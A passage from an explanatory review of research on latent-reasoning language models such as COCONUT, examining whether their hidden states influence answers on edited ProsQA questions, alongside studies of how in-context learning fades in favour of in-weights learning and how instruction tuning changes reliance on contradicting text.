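They also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with roughly ten times as many weights as GPT-2. With COCONUT, it wrote all its steps for three epochs and then gained a latent state every two epochs. Its CFR fell by 42.3 points (95% interval 36.7 to 47.9) between epoch 6, the first with two latent states, and epoch 9, the last with three. GPT-2's CFR fell by 41.2 points over the equivalent stretch, epochs 11 to 20. The falls were almost the same size even though these two stages took four epochs for Llama and ten for GPT-2, which suggests that the number of replaced steps matters more than the amount of training. With CODI,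 Llama followed few edits from its earliest checkpoints, as GPT-2 did.

Jin and colleagues also followed the original GPT-2 run's accuracy on answer-preserving edits through training. The table compares the two kinds of edit on the 345 questions that allow both:

| Type of edit | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | 79.4% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Correct answer changes | 62.6% | 43.2% | 20.9% |

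Accuracy on answer-preserving edits rose along with accuracy on the originals. It had already gained seven points at epoch 16, when accuracy on answer-changing edits dropped by 19, so the model was not getting worse at edited questions in general. The model would show this pattern if it ignored the edited sentence, or if it relied on a clue, such as the number of incoming edges, that the answer-preserving edits mostly left intact.

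### How far the result reaches

Both models are tiny compared with those in public use, and the test covers a single artificial task. Apart from COCONUT on GPT-2, each curve comes from one training run. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions, so they don't show how much the results might differ in a second training run.

The result also concerns pretrained models that learn to give up written steps, and models trained from scratch may behave differently. Cheng and Zhang trained two latent-state models from random weights, using only questions and answers. These models relied much less on the number of incoming edges than the answer-only model did. They also did better than both the answer-only model and the model that wrote its steps on questions that took 7 to 12 steps, after training on questions that took at most six.

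Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a simplified version of ProsQA. A two-layer model trained from scratch scored 94.5% with its latent states and 13.8% without them, whereas removing them made no difference to the fine-tuned GPT-2. Neither group tracked CFR during training, so it's unclear whether models like these would keep following edits as their accuracy rose. But their results make it unlikely that latent states alone are enough to cause retention.

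## Why the shift happens when written steps are removed

COCONUT's CFR fell each time a latent state replaced a written step, so an explanation can start with what a written step does during training. While the model has to write "Every dax is a wug", training penalises any other word in the place of "wug", and the reliable way to get that word right is to find the sentence about daxes in the question. A latent state contains no words, so that penalty disappears with the step. COCONUT's training loss is

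L = −(1/|T|) · Σ log p(x | everything before x), summed over every word x in T

where T is the text that the model still has to write and |T| is its length. For the question about Tom, T at first contains three steps and the answer. With three latent states, it contains only "Tom is a fep." Training adjusts the latent states only to make these remaining words easier to predict.

A shortcut from question to answer makes those words easier to predict too. The only real uncertainty in the answer is between "fep" and "zup", and guessing between them gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A clue that picks the right candidate 80% of the time can lower the loss to 0.50, and one that is right 96.5% of the time can lower it to 0.15. Such a clue barely helps while the model writes its steps, because the last step already ends with the answer.

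Any part of this account could be wrong. Longer training might have caused the fall in CFR, the latent states might do the same reasoning as the written steps after all, or ProsQA might not contain a good enough clue.

### Delaying the replacement

Between epochs 15 and 16, the model gained a third latent state but also went through the training data once more. To separate the two effects, Jin and colleagues trained the epoch 15 checkpoint for six more epochs with two latent states before adding the third. CFR stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 for those six epochs, so longer training alone had almost no effect. CFR then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch with three latent states (95% interval for the fall, 15 to 29 points).

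When the drop occurs also depends on the length of the chain. COCONUT replaces steps from the front, so the third latent state removes the last written step of a three-step question but leaves two written steps in a five-step one. In the delayed run, adding the third latent state cut CFR on three-step questions from 0.63 to 0.25. In the original run, too, CFR fell most on three-step questions at that stage, and chains of each length lost most of their responsiveness either when their last written step disappeared or one stage earlier. The model that always wrote its steps had a CFR near 0.7 at every length, so the pattern doesn't come from some lengths being harder to edit. The earlier losses may occur because the only written step left at that stage is the one that ends with the answer, so a clue to the answer already helps with the last word of that step.

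Resetting the optimiser doesn't by itself cause the falls in CFR, although it could make the arrival of a new latent state more disruptive, since every arrival coincides with a reset. The optimiser is the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, and the version used here, AdamW, keeps running averages of recent errors to decide how large each change should be. COCONUT's training code discards these averages at the start of every epoch, which could disrupt what the model has learned. But a new latent state arrives at only six of the run's 49 boundaries between epochs. CFR fell by an average of 11 points at those six and rose by an average of 0.4 points at the other 43. The largest fall among the 43 was 16.7 points, one epoch after the third latent state arrived. The delayed run also reset its optimiser every epoch, and its CFR held steady until the third latent state.

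The delayed run links the model following the edit less to the replacement of written steps, but that replacement both changes the task's format and removes a training target. When Jin and colleagues gave each latent state its own target, the final CFR rose but stayed far below the written-step model's, so the missing target is probably only part of the cause.

### Overwriting the latent states

If latent states did the work of the steps they replaced, overwriting them should change the model's answers. Jin and colleagues replaced every latent state with one of three things: zeros, the average state at that position across 256 questions, or random noise of the same overall size as the original state. The model then went on to answer from the replaced states. The output change rate is the share of questions on which its answer changed:

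output change rate = Pr(answer with replaced states ≠ answer with the model's own states)

The table sets the rate for random noise beside CFR.

| Epoch | Latent states | Output change rate | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 13.9% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.1% | 0.72 |
| 15 | 2 | 6.5% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 3 | 6.2% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.8% | 0.28 |
| 48 | 6 | 0.0% | 0.17 |

By epoch 48, the model's answers no longer depended on its latent states in any way this test could detect. The rate fell even though the noise replaced more states each time. Replacing only the first state gave the same trend, from 4.0% of answers at epoch 15 to none at epoch 48. The rate also fell in the two repeat runs, from 11% and 13% at epoch 6 to 2% and 1% at epoch 25.

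The output change rate and CFR both fall over the whole run, as Jin and colleagues describe, and for Llama the two have a correlation of 0.89 across ten checkpoints. But any two quantities that both fall during training will correlate strongly, and these two fell at different times. The output change rate halved between epochs 6 and 15, while CFR hardly moved. The rate then stayed almost level between epochs 15 and 16, when CFR fell by 31 points. In one of the repeat runs, the rate rose slightly (from 6.4% to 7.0%) as CFR fell by 45 points. Fading latent states therefore seem unlikely to have caused the drop in CFR, since their influence stayed about the same while it happened.

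At epoch 15, the model's CFR was 0.68, even though noise in both latent states changed only 6.5% of its answers. It most likely followed edits through the steps it still wrote. Two latent states replace "Tom is a dax" and "Every dax is a wug", and the model writes the third step. In 335 of the 405 pairs, the edit changes the last statement of the path, here "Every wug is a fep". The model can follow that edit by finding and copying the sentence about wugs, which now ends in "zup". Adding the third latent state removes this written step from three-step questions. On this reading, the latent states never performed the steps they replaced, and the model followed edits for as long as it wrote out the step that the edit had changed. Separate results for edits to the last statement and edits earlier in the chain would test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report them.

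In one experiment, the model read the edited question but received the latent states it had computed for the original, or the other way round. Across 405 pairs, both directions and three checkpoints (epochs 15, 16 and 48), this changed 2 of 2,430 answers. Moving only the first two states also changed 2 of 2,430. This isn't surprising at epoch 15, where the first two states usually stand for steps that the edit didn't change. At epoch 48, however, all the steps are latent, and the transferred states still made almost no difference. But the model could always read the question it was answering, so the states could contain information about the premises that the question overrode.

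Results for individual pairs support the same conclusion, because the latent states lost influence whether or not the model kept following the edit. Noise can weaken an answer without changing it, so Jin and colleagues also measured how much it reduced the model's preference for its chosen candidate on the edited questions. In the 68 pairs that the model followed at epoch 15 but answered with retention at epochs 16 and 48, noise typically cut the odds in favour of the chosen candidate by a factor of 5.5 at epoch 15, 1.8 at epoch 16 and 1.2 at epoch 48. In the 41 pairs that the model followed at both epochs 15 and 48, the factor fell in much the same way, from 6.9 to 2.5 to 1.1.

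### Other tests of whether latent states matter

Several groups have reached a similar conclusion about finished models. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped models early and forced them to answer. On ProsQA, GPT-2 trained with written steps needed 92% of its steps, on average, to reach its final answer, while GPT-2 trained with COCONUT needed 0.0% of its latent states. When Aswal and colleagues removed the latent states from their own COCONUT model, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

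Larger models show a weaker version of the same effect. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion weights, then swapped intermediate steps between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers, and swapping latent states changed 8% to 23%. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy dropped from 75.2% to 37.3% with swapped written steps, but only from 71.3% to 69.9% with swapped latent states. However, the models had learned to use latent states on a logic dataset, and may not have learned to use them for questions about law or medicine.

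COCONUT's training schedule seems to matter more than its latent states. COCONUT replaces written steps with hidden states fed back into the model. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same schedule but replaced each written step with a learned filler token that was the same for every question. It scored 95.4%, and 95.6% with the fillers removed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 to answer in three ways, depending on a control token: directly, after written steps, or after COCONUT's latent states. It scored 94.2% both when answering directly and when using latent states, whereas a model trained only to answer directly scored 76.0%. Training on the written steps evidently helped it answer even when it produced no steps.

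If models ignore latent states because those states have no training targets, methods that supply targets should make models depend on them more. Cui and colleagues compared several methods by adding noise to the latent states that was more than a hundred times larger than a typical state. CoLaR trains each latent state to match an average of the representations of several written tokens. Noise lowered its ProsQA accuracy with GPT-2 from 77.5% to 46.8%, close to chance. SIM-CoT trains a model to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent state, but its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 75.6%. So a model can store a step in a latent state and still not need it for the answer. Cui and colleagues did get COCONUT to depend on its latent states, but only by combining two changes to its training.

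Two of their tables differ on GPT-2's accuracy under noise with ordinary COCONUT. One gives 89.0%, and the other gives 97.8%, the same as without noise. Both are far above chance, so the conclusion holds either way. Their comparison with written steps is less informative than it looks. Noise in the last token before the answer cut the accuracy of GPT-2 with written steps from 81.0% to zero. On a question with two candidates, a model that had only lost its reasoning would still be right about half the time, so the noise must have stopped it from giving a usable answer.

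Aswal and colleagues object to dividing latent states into "used" and "bypassed", because a model may have several ways of reaching an answer and fall back on one when researchers remove another. They therefore ran COCONUT on one question's prompt while inserting the latent states from a different question. On ProsQA, this did not bring back the other question's answer. They also looked for the directions in each latent state that most affect the loss. Deleting these directions did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed more answers than doing the same to random directions. The latent states can therefore influence the answer when amplified enough, but at their normal size they seem to contribute very little on ProsQA.

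### The shortcut in ProsQA

GPT-2 has twelve layers and could conceivably trace a short chain while it processes the question, so a model that answers straight from the question isn't necessarily using a shortcut. But a model that traced the chain from Tom would normally reach zup after the edit. COCONUT at epoch 48 did so in only 17% of the pairs where it had got the original question right. In the other pairs, it probably relied on something the edit had left in place.

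Cheng and Zhang found that fewer statements tend to end with the correct candidate's name, a clue that could explain the shift. Using it takes little computation, since a model only has to compare how often two names occur at the end of a sentence. The clue works equally well in the training, validation and test questions because one program generated them all, so a model that relies on it can score well on validation. Jin and colleagues' edits also make the clue favour the original answer more strongly.

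This remains a good explanation for the answer-only model's near-zero CFR. In Cheng and Zhang's tests, a model that had filler tokens before the answer also depended strongly on the clue. Their model with written steps hardly depended on it, which fits the high CFR of the model with written steps in Jin and colleagues' runs.

The explanation is more doubtful for COCONUT. Its accuracy of 96.5% is well above the answer-only model's, so it must use a better clue or combine several. It also still follows some edits. Cheng and Zhang's latent-state models also relied on the clue much less, although they were trained differently. COCONUT might instead reject the candidate that belongs to the second starting point (Davis in the ProsQA example), but it would then have to trace chains from Davis, which is no easier than tracing them from Tom.

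Cheng and Zhang also found that, among the categories the person belongs to directly, those leading to the correct candidate tend to have fewer incoming edges and more outgoing ones. This pattern could help a model choose the right branch, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would keep its original answer, since following that branch to its end would lead to the edited answer.

One way to settle whether COCONUT relied on the count would be to run Cheng and Zhang's test, which changes the two counts but not the correct answer, on Jin and colleagues' checkpoints. If it did, its accuracy should drop when the correct candidate ends more sentences than the wrong one. COCONUT probably learned some shortcut, but which one remains a conjecture.

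### Arithmetic: the opposite trend

If removing written steps were enough to make latent states irrelevant, they should also be irrelevant on other tasks. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with COCONUT on two versions of the GSM8K problems, one where the model chose between the correct number and a wrong one, and one where it had to produce the number itself. They then replaced all the latent states with noise, as they had done on ProsQA.

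| Version of GSM8K | Output change rate, epoch 4 | Output change rate, epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 32% | 10% |
| Open answer | 64% | 87% |

The latent states lost influence with two options, as on ProsQA, but gained influence with open answers. Because noise can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, Jin and colleagues also inserted latent states from other GSM8K problems. Influence followed the same trends, falling from 33% to 11% with two options and rising from 89% to 93% with open answers.

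Other studies also found that latent states matter for open arithmetic. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, COCONUT's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the intermediate results out of the latent states by checking which words or numbers each state would have produced if the model had written it out. For GPT-2 with COCONUT, they found a complete correct solution this way in 54% of the problems it answered correctly. This rose to 93% when they allowed for alternative solutions and for numbers taken directly from the question, while they found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time.

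They also changed a number in the problem, three times for each step, and checked whether the intermediate result in the latent state changed to match. This is a changed-premise test on the latent state itself. In 67% of the correctly answered problems, they found a chain of steps leading to the answer in which every step passed all three checks. The figure was 93% when each step had to pass at least one. Both figures were much lower for Llama with COCONUT. Still, the GPT-2 result shows that later words alone can train latent states to hold intermediate results that depend on the premises. This probably requires a task on which no easy clue gives the answer away.

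Two-option questions may encourage shortcuts that open ones prevent, but the evidence is not conclusive. A model choosing between two numbers can reject an implausible one without doing the calculation, and COCONUT did better than written steps on the two-option version (86.8% against 82.8%) but worse on the open one (35.6% against 44.6%). When Jin and colleagues replaced the two-option model's latent states with zeros, 18% of its wrong answers became right, although with two options any change to a wrong answer is likely to correct it.

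But the two models differ in more than the answer format. They started from different models, each already trained to write out its steps on its own version of the problems, and each trend comes from a single training run. The wrong options came from an existing collection, intermediate values in the solution, or small changes to the correct number, and any of these might contain clues. The rates also aren't directly comparable. If noise made a model answer at random, about half its answers would change with two options, but nearly all would with open answers. This exaggerates the gap between 10% and 87%, though it can't explain why one rate fell while the other rose.

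The comparison therefore shows that COCONUT's schedule doesn't always make latent states irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the answer format causes the difference. Jin and colleagues also didn't edit the premises of the GSM8K problems, so they have no CFR for either version. A model whose answers depend heavily on its latent states could still give its original answer when a number in the problem changes.

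## How small transformers switch from the prompt to their weights

COCONUT's shift came as training removed its written steps. Researchers have found a similar shift in small transformers trained on a task that stayed the same throughout. Transformers are the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most other language models.

### Two sources for one answer

In the usual version of the task, a prompt contains a few images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and ends with one more image, the query, which the model has to label. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. At least one labelled image in every training prompt shows the same character as the query, and each character keeps the same label throughout training.

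A model can therefore get the answer in two ways. With in-context learning, it finds the matching character in the prompt and copies its label. With in-weights learning, it stores the link between character and label in its weights and doesn't need the labelled images. Both give the right answer to every training prompt, so training accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

The label-flip test shows whether a model relies on its prompt or its weights. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and character Y always has label 25. The test prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must then label another drawing of X. A model that relies on the prompt answers 25, which corresponds to following an edit, while one that relies on its weights answers 24, which corresponds to keeping the original answer.

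### In-context learning appears and then fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration of this switch in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images, three of them showing the query's character. To measure in-context learning, they randomly relabelled the characters in the test prompts with 0 and 1. The weights held no link between the characters and these labels, so a model that ignored the prompt would be right half the time.

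Accuracy on this test rose above chance, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the model slowly got better at prompts that contained no matching character, which it could answer only from its weights.

In-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' experiments even though every training prompt contained a match, so copying from the prompt was enough to solve the whole task. Earlier work had seen it fade when some training prompts lacked a match, which is easy to explain because a model needs its weights for those prompts. A previous study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper models lost the ability at about the same rate, and it also faded when the researchers replaced the images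 with word representations from Meta's Llama models. They did not test language models trained on ordinary text.

### Shared parts: the "coopetition" account

It is odd that in-context learning appears at all if the weights end up supplying the answer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, based on a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. The model had two layers, and each prompt contained two labelled images drawn from 12,800 characters, including rotated and flipped copies.

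In label-flip tests run throughout training, the model at first mostly gave the label from the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, it had both strategies, and its score on the test fell below 50% and towards zero. By the end, it gave the label from training every time.

The later strategy still used the prompt. The model barely beat chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. When that label was present but paired with the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. So the model picked whichever label in the prompt its weights linked to the query. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

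A transformer's attention heads copy information between positions in the prompt, and this is how the two strategies use them:

| | In-context learning | Context-constrained in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | copies each image's information to the label after it | leaves each label with information about itself only |
| Layer 2 | finds the label that matches the query and copies it to the output | the same |

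A label matches the query in the first case because it carries information about the image next to it, and in the second because the weights associate it with the query's character. Layer 2 barely has to change. When the researchers put the final version of layer 2 into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they fixed layer 1 at an earlier checkpoint, the switch stopped there.

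Sharing layer 2 also helps explain why in-context learning comes first. The researchers trained a new model on prompts that reassigned the labels every time, so that only in-context learning could work. The model made very little progress for a long time, but when it was given the layer 2 weights from the end of the ordinary run, it learned quickly. Those weights might have helped only because the ordinary run had already gone through in-context learning, so the researchers also took layer 2 from a model whose training data allowed only the later strategy. Weights from between about 10 and 32 million prompts still worked, but earlier and later ones did not. As the later strategy slowly develops, it seems to supply a part that in-context learning needs, and in-context learning is quicker to complete. Once the later strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even on data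 that allowed both.

"Coopetition" is a term for rivals that also cooperate. The researchers capture it in a small mathematical model, whose loss can be written as

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · ‖a‖² · ‖d‖²

E₁, the error of in-context learning, depends on its own part a and two shared parts, b and c. E₂, the error of the later strategy, depends on its own part d and the same b and c. The last term penalises having a and d at once, since both need layer 1. The constant μ puts in-context learning at a small disadvantage that training cannot remove. Because a had 20 numbers in the simulation and d had 160, a was quicker to learn. It grew first, then shrank back to zero as d grew.

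The model predicts that if μ were zero, the quicker strategy should win and stay, so it can be tested even if it was built to produce this pattern. The handicap μ represents plausibly comes from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so the researchers put the exact query image in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

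### A gate between two predictors

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, leave the circuits aside and ask which source gives fewer errors. Their theoretical model combines an in-weights predictor g, which sees only the query x, with an in-context predictor h, which uses the labels in the prompt:

f(prompt) = α · g(x) + (1 − α) · h(prompt)

The gate α can differ for every prompt. Ideally, it is 1 when g has the lower expected error on new data and 0 when h does. Ordinary step-by-step training can provably come close to this choice, because each new training example also serves as a small test of both predictors.

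For example, suppose there are two possible labels, and each time an item appears it has its usual label with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. The prompt shows the item once. Copying the label from the prompt fails when either that label or the correct answer, but not both, is the unusual one. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, however long training lasts. The in-weights predictor outputs the label that appeared most often with that item in training.

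| Times the item appeared in training | In-weights error | In-context error | Gate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | prompt |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | either |
| 3 | about 12% | 18% | weights |
| very many | 10% | 18% | weights |

The switch therefore happens early for common items and late for rare ones. It can also fail to happen if the prompt and the answer always share the same unusual label, because copying is then always correct, while answering from the weights is still wrong 10% of the time.

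Experiments with small transformers mostly agreed with the theory. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while one model used its weights for some questions and the prompt for others. When the inputs were noisy enough, memorising became too hard and in-context learning never faded. But one result on Omniglot contradicted the theory. With the noisiest images, a model trained to rely on its weights never did better than one trained to rely on the prompt, yet the main transformer still lost its in-context learning as the training set grew.

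The theory also doesn't settle the case from 2023, where both the prompt and the weights could in principle give perfect answers. When Chan and colleagues tested such a case, in-context learning lasted for millions of steps on artificial data but weakened on Omniglot. One possible reason is that attention can't match different drawings perfectly, so using the prompt would produce slightly more error. The result with identical images supports this explanation.

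They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise where eight people live, and it learned six of the cities. They then added a contradicting sentence to each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg." Before fine-tuning, the model had answered "Kjheergg" for everyone. After fine-tuning, it gave the city from the prompt for two of the six people whose city it had learned, the memorised city for two and some other made-up word for two. When the added sentence named a real city, Toronto, the model almost always followed the prompt. The sample is tiny, but it shows the same conflict that arises in larger models when a passage contradicts a known fact.

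### Accuracy against complexity

The gate explains why a model would eventually use its weights, but it explains less about why the model starts with a strategy that works on new tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this with a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of their tasks, a model is given balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the next ball. A memorising predictor works out which known urn the balls came from and uses that urn's proportions. A generalising predictor counts only the balls in the prompt, so it also works for a new urn.

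The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns, but it has to store all of them. Early in training, there is little evidence of its advantage, and a bias towards simple solutions favours counting. As evidence accumulates, the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. More urns make the memorising predictor more complex, so the switch should come later. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the delay grows faster than the number of urns. Their theory, which has only three adjustable numbers and does not use the weights, closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, on this task and two others.

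Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether this switch requires competing circuits. They used kernel regression, which can't develop circuits because it compares a new input with the training examples through a fixed measure of similarity. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden linear rule, and the training data contained only a limited set of rules. With more training examples, the error on new rules first fell and then rose, while the error on the training rules kept falling.

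The researchers explain this by breaking the memorising solution into simple and complex terms. The method learns the simple terms first, and these alone come close to the general solution. In-context learning would then be an unfinished stage of memorising. The experiments stopped at 50,000 examples, and the rest of the curve, up to a trillion, comes from theory. But as the theory predicted, transformers memorised the training rules much later when the researchers removed the complex statistical patterns from the set and kept the number of rules the same.

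The kernel result means that a rise and fall in in-context learning alone doesn't show that two circuits are competing. It doesn't refute the coopetition account, which describes what happens inside one particular transformer. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also finds separate components for the two strategies in a two-layer model, and they compete during training.

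### What slows, prevents or reverses the switch

Anything that makes memorising harder tends to delay the switch. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 made in-context learning peak higher and decline more slowly. An uneven distribution had a similar effect when the second most common character appeared half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. But when they made the distribution much more uneven, in-context learning never appeared, because a few characters made up most of the data and the model could memorise them. Word frequencies in natural language are uneven too, which may be one reason nobody had reported the fading in large language models.

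L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, stopped the decline of in-context learning throughout the experiment. It also reversed the balance somewhat, as in-weights learning rose and then faded. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising the feed-forward layers, where transformers are thought to store much of their knowledge, helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Still, feed-forward layers can't be essential to the switch, because the two-layer model from 2025 had none.

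Regularisation does not protect every form of in-context learning. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a model can use a word it has never seen. The researchers trained small classifiers to read a word's part of speech from BERT's internal states at different checkpoints. In "The happy is dog", position suggests that "happy" is a noun, while stored knowledge makes it an adjective. As BERT's training went on, the classifiers' answers shifted from position to stored knowledge, much like the result of a label-flip test. When the researchers replaced the words with random embeddings (an embedding is the list of numbers representing a word at the model's input), accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. These tests show what information the internal states contain, but BERT may not use all of it.

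As a remedy, they tried resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps on a small artificial version of the task, so the model could not rely on what it had stored about individual words. The model kept its ability to handle new words and eventually used the context even for common ones, but it could no longer memorise anything useful in its embeddings. Resetting them only during an early part of training gave a better balance, with the model using its weights for common words and the context for rare or new ones. L2 regularisation did not achieve this.

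Anand and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model, GPT-2 Large, replacing the embeddings of about 10% of the words in each step with random ones and restoring the originals after each update. This made the model much better at simple logical arguments containing unseen words, but ordinary fine-tuning did not.

### Too much dependence on the prompt

Training can also make a model rely too much on the prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, argue that when the prompt regularly contains the needed information, training puts less pressure on the model to store it in its weights. They call the result "context addiction", where the model does well with helpful context and badly when the context is missing or misleading.

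Their clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the same field as the question. Training with more documents from the question's field led to better answers when the test documents supported the correct option, but to worse answers when there were no documents and more errors when the documents supported a wrong option. Because there were always eight documents in training, prompt length alone can't easily explain the difference.

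Updating only the attention layers made the models depend more on the documents, while updating only the feed-forward layers made them more robust when documents were missing or misleading. This fits the 2023 finding that a penalty on the feed-forward layers preserved in-context learning.

The evidence from pretraining, the initial training on general text, is less direct. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million weights on the same amount of text from long books, but varied how much text the models could see at once. Scores on multiple-choice questions without supporting text peaked when the models could see about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), then declined. Greater dependence on context could cause the decline, but so could the mismatch between long training passages and short test questions. The researchers found signs that the best training passage length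 depends partly on the length of the test items.

They also prove that a longer context never increases the minimum information a model must store to reach a given error rate, because the model can ignore the extra text. A model trained on longer contexts may therefore be able to store less, but the proof doesn't show that training will lead it to do so.

A model with context addiction might score very well on CFR by following every edited premise, because the prompt is always right in a changed-premise test. The same model would also repeat false claims from a document in its prompt when asked about the real world.

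### Where the analogy with an edited premise holds

The label-flip test and the changed-premise test both change the prompt so that two sources that used to agree now lead to different answers. Each test can reveal a shift that ordinary accuracy does not show. Late in training, the two-layer transformer chose between the labels in the prompt, and COCONUT at epoch 48 chose between the candidates in the query. A model can therefore read part of the prompt and still give its original answer.

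The analogy does not hold for the source of that answer. In the character task, the weights contain the label that the model falls back on, because training repeatedly paired it with that character. For a new ProsQA question, the weights contain at most a general clue for picking a candidate. A low CFR on ProsQA is therefore not evidence of a stored association, unlike a low score on the label-flip test.

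The timing also differs. In the character task, more training on the same data is enough to cause the switch, whereas longer training alone barely changed COCONUT's CFR. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity doesn't fully apply to COCONUT either. It predicts a move from a simple general method to a more complex memorised one, but counting how often two names end a sentence is simpler than tracing a chain of categories.

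The idea of a gate may transfer better to COCONUT. Without written steps, tracing the chain may cause more errors on the training questions than using a clue. If so, a model that learned to use the more accurate route would switch from tracing the chain to using the clue when the steps were removed. No one has measured the error of each route in COCONUT, so this is only a plausible explanation of its shift.

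Finally, the label-flip test measures only whether a model relies on the prompt or its weights. If the prompt labels X as 25 but a year of training labelled it 24, either answer is defensible. An edited ProsQA question has only one correct answer, so keeping the original answer is a mistake.

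## Instruction tuning and text that contradicts a known fact

A changed premise about the real world, unlike an edit to a ProsQA question, can contradict what the model learned in training. In "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", the changed premise makes the answer Italy, but the model learned that the tower is in France. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

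The "if" means the model should accept the premise, so "France" is the wrong answer. Many conflict tests leave out the "if" and present a false statement as background, then ask a plain question, such as what the capital of Afghanistan is. A model that gives the true answer has not followed the text, but that answer is more useful to a user who wanted the truth.

Whether a model relies on its stored knowledge or on the prompt depends partly on how well it has learned the fact. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that models rely on stored knowledge for facts they hold with high confidence and on the prompt for less familiar ones. To find the origin of this behaviour, Kim and colleagues trained language models on data whose properties they controlled. The behaviour emerged reliably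 only when the data combined repeated information within a document, a moderate amount of inconsistency within a document, and a very uneven distribution of facts, with some common and many rare.

Repetition, inconsistency and rare facts could each help a model learn to use both the document and its stored knowledge, though people usually regard them as flaws in training data. Repetition rewards copying from earlier in the document. Inconsistency makes copying unreliable, so stored knowledge becomes useful. The model has no stored knowledge of rare facts, so it still needs the document for those. This is only a plausible reading, but it agrees with the theory of Chan and colleagues, in which in-weights learning takes over common items first. Kim and colleagues report the same dynamics in the pretraining of real language models, and they find that later training can change which source a model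 prefers.

### Reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

Instruction tuning turns a model that only continues text into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this tuning makes models better at using the prompt only at first, even though many of the instructions come with a passage to work from.

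They tuned three open models with about seven billion weights each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) for up to two epochs, using three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on text that contradicted well-known facts. One test used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped some details. Another had 400 questions about fictional world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat, so the answer based on the passage is Herat. The last test asked for a familiar saying with a different ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy".

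The main measure, counterfactual accuracy, is the share of replies that contain the answer given in the text. Like edited accuracy, it covers every question, including any the model could not have answered from memory.

When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on TULU, its counterfactual accuracy on the world events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Averaged over the conflict tests, it rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after counterfactual accuracy began to fall. One of these benchmarks was SQuAD, a reading test whose passages agree with the facts, so a model can do well on it while relying less and less on the passage.

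The same rise and fall appeared with the other models and datasets, and when the researchers updated all of Llama 2's weights instead of a small added set. The model's reliance on the given text still fell when they told it to answer only from that text, so the ambiguity of a plain question doesn't explain the result. The results on sayings also support this, since those prompts explicitly ask for the unusual ending.

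Continued training on the same data is enough to cause this fall, as happened with the small transformers that learned to label characters. COCONUT's CFR instead fell when training removed written steps.

### Which examples cause the fall

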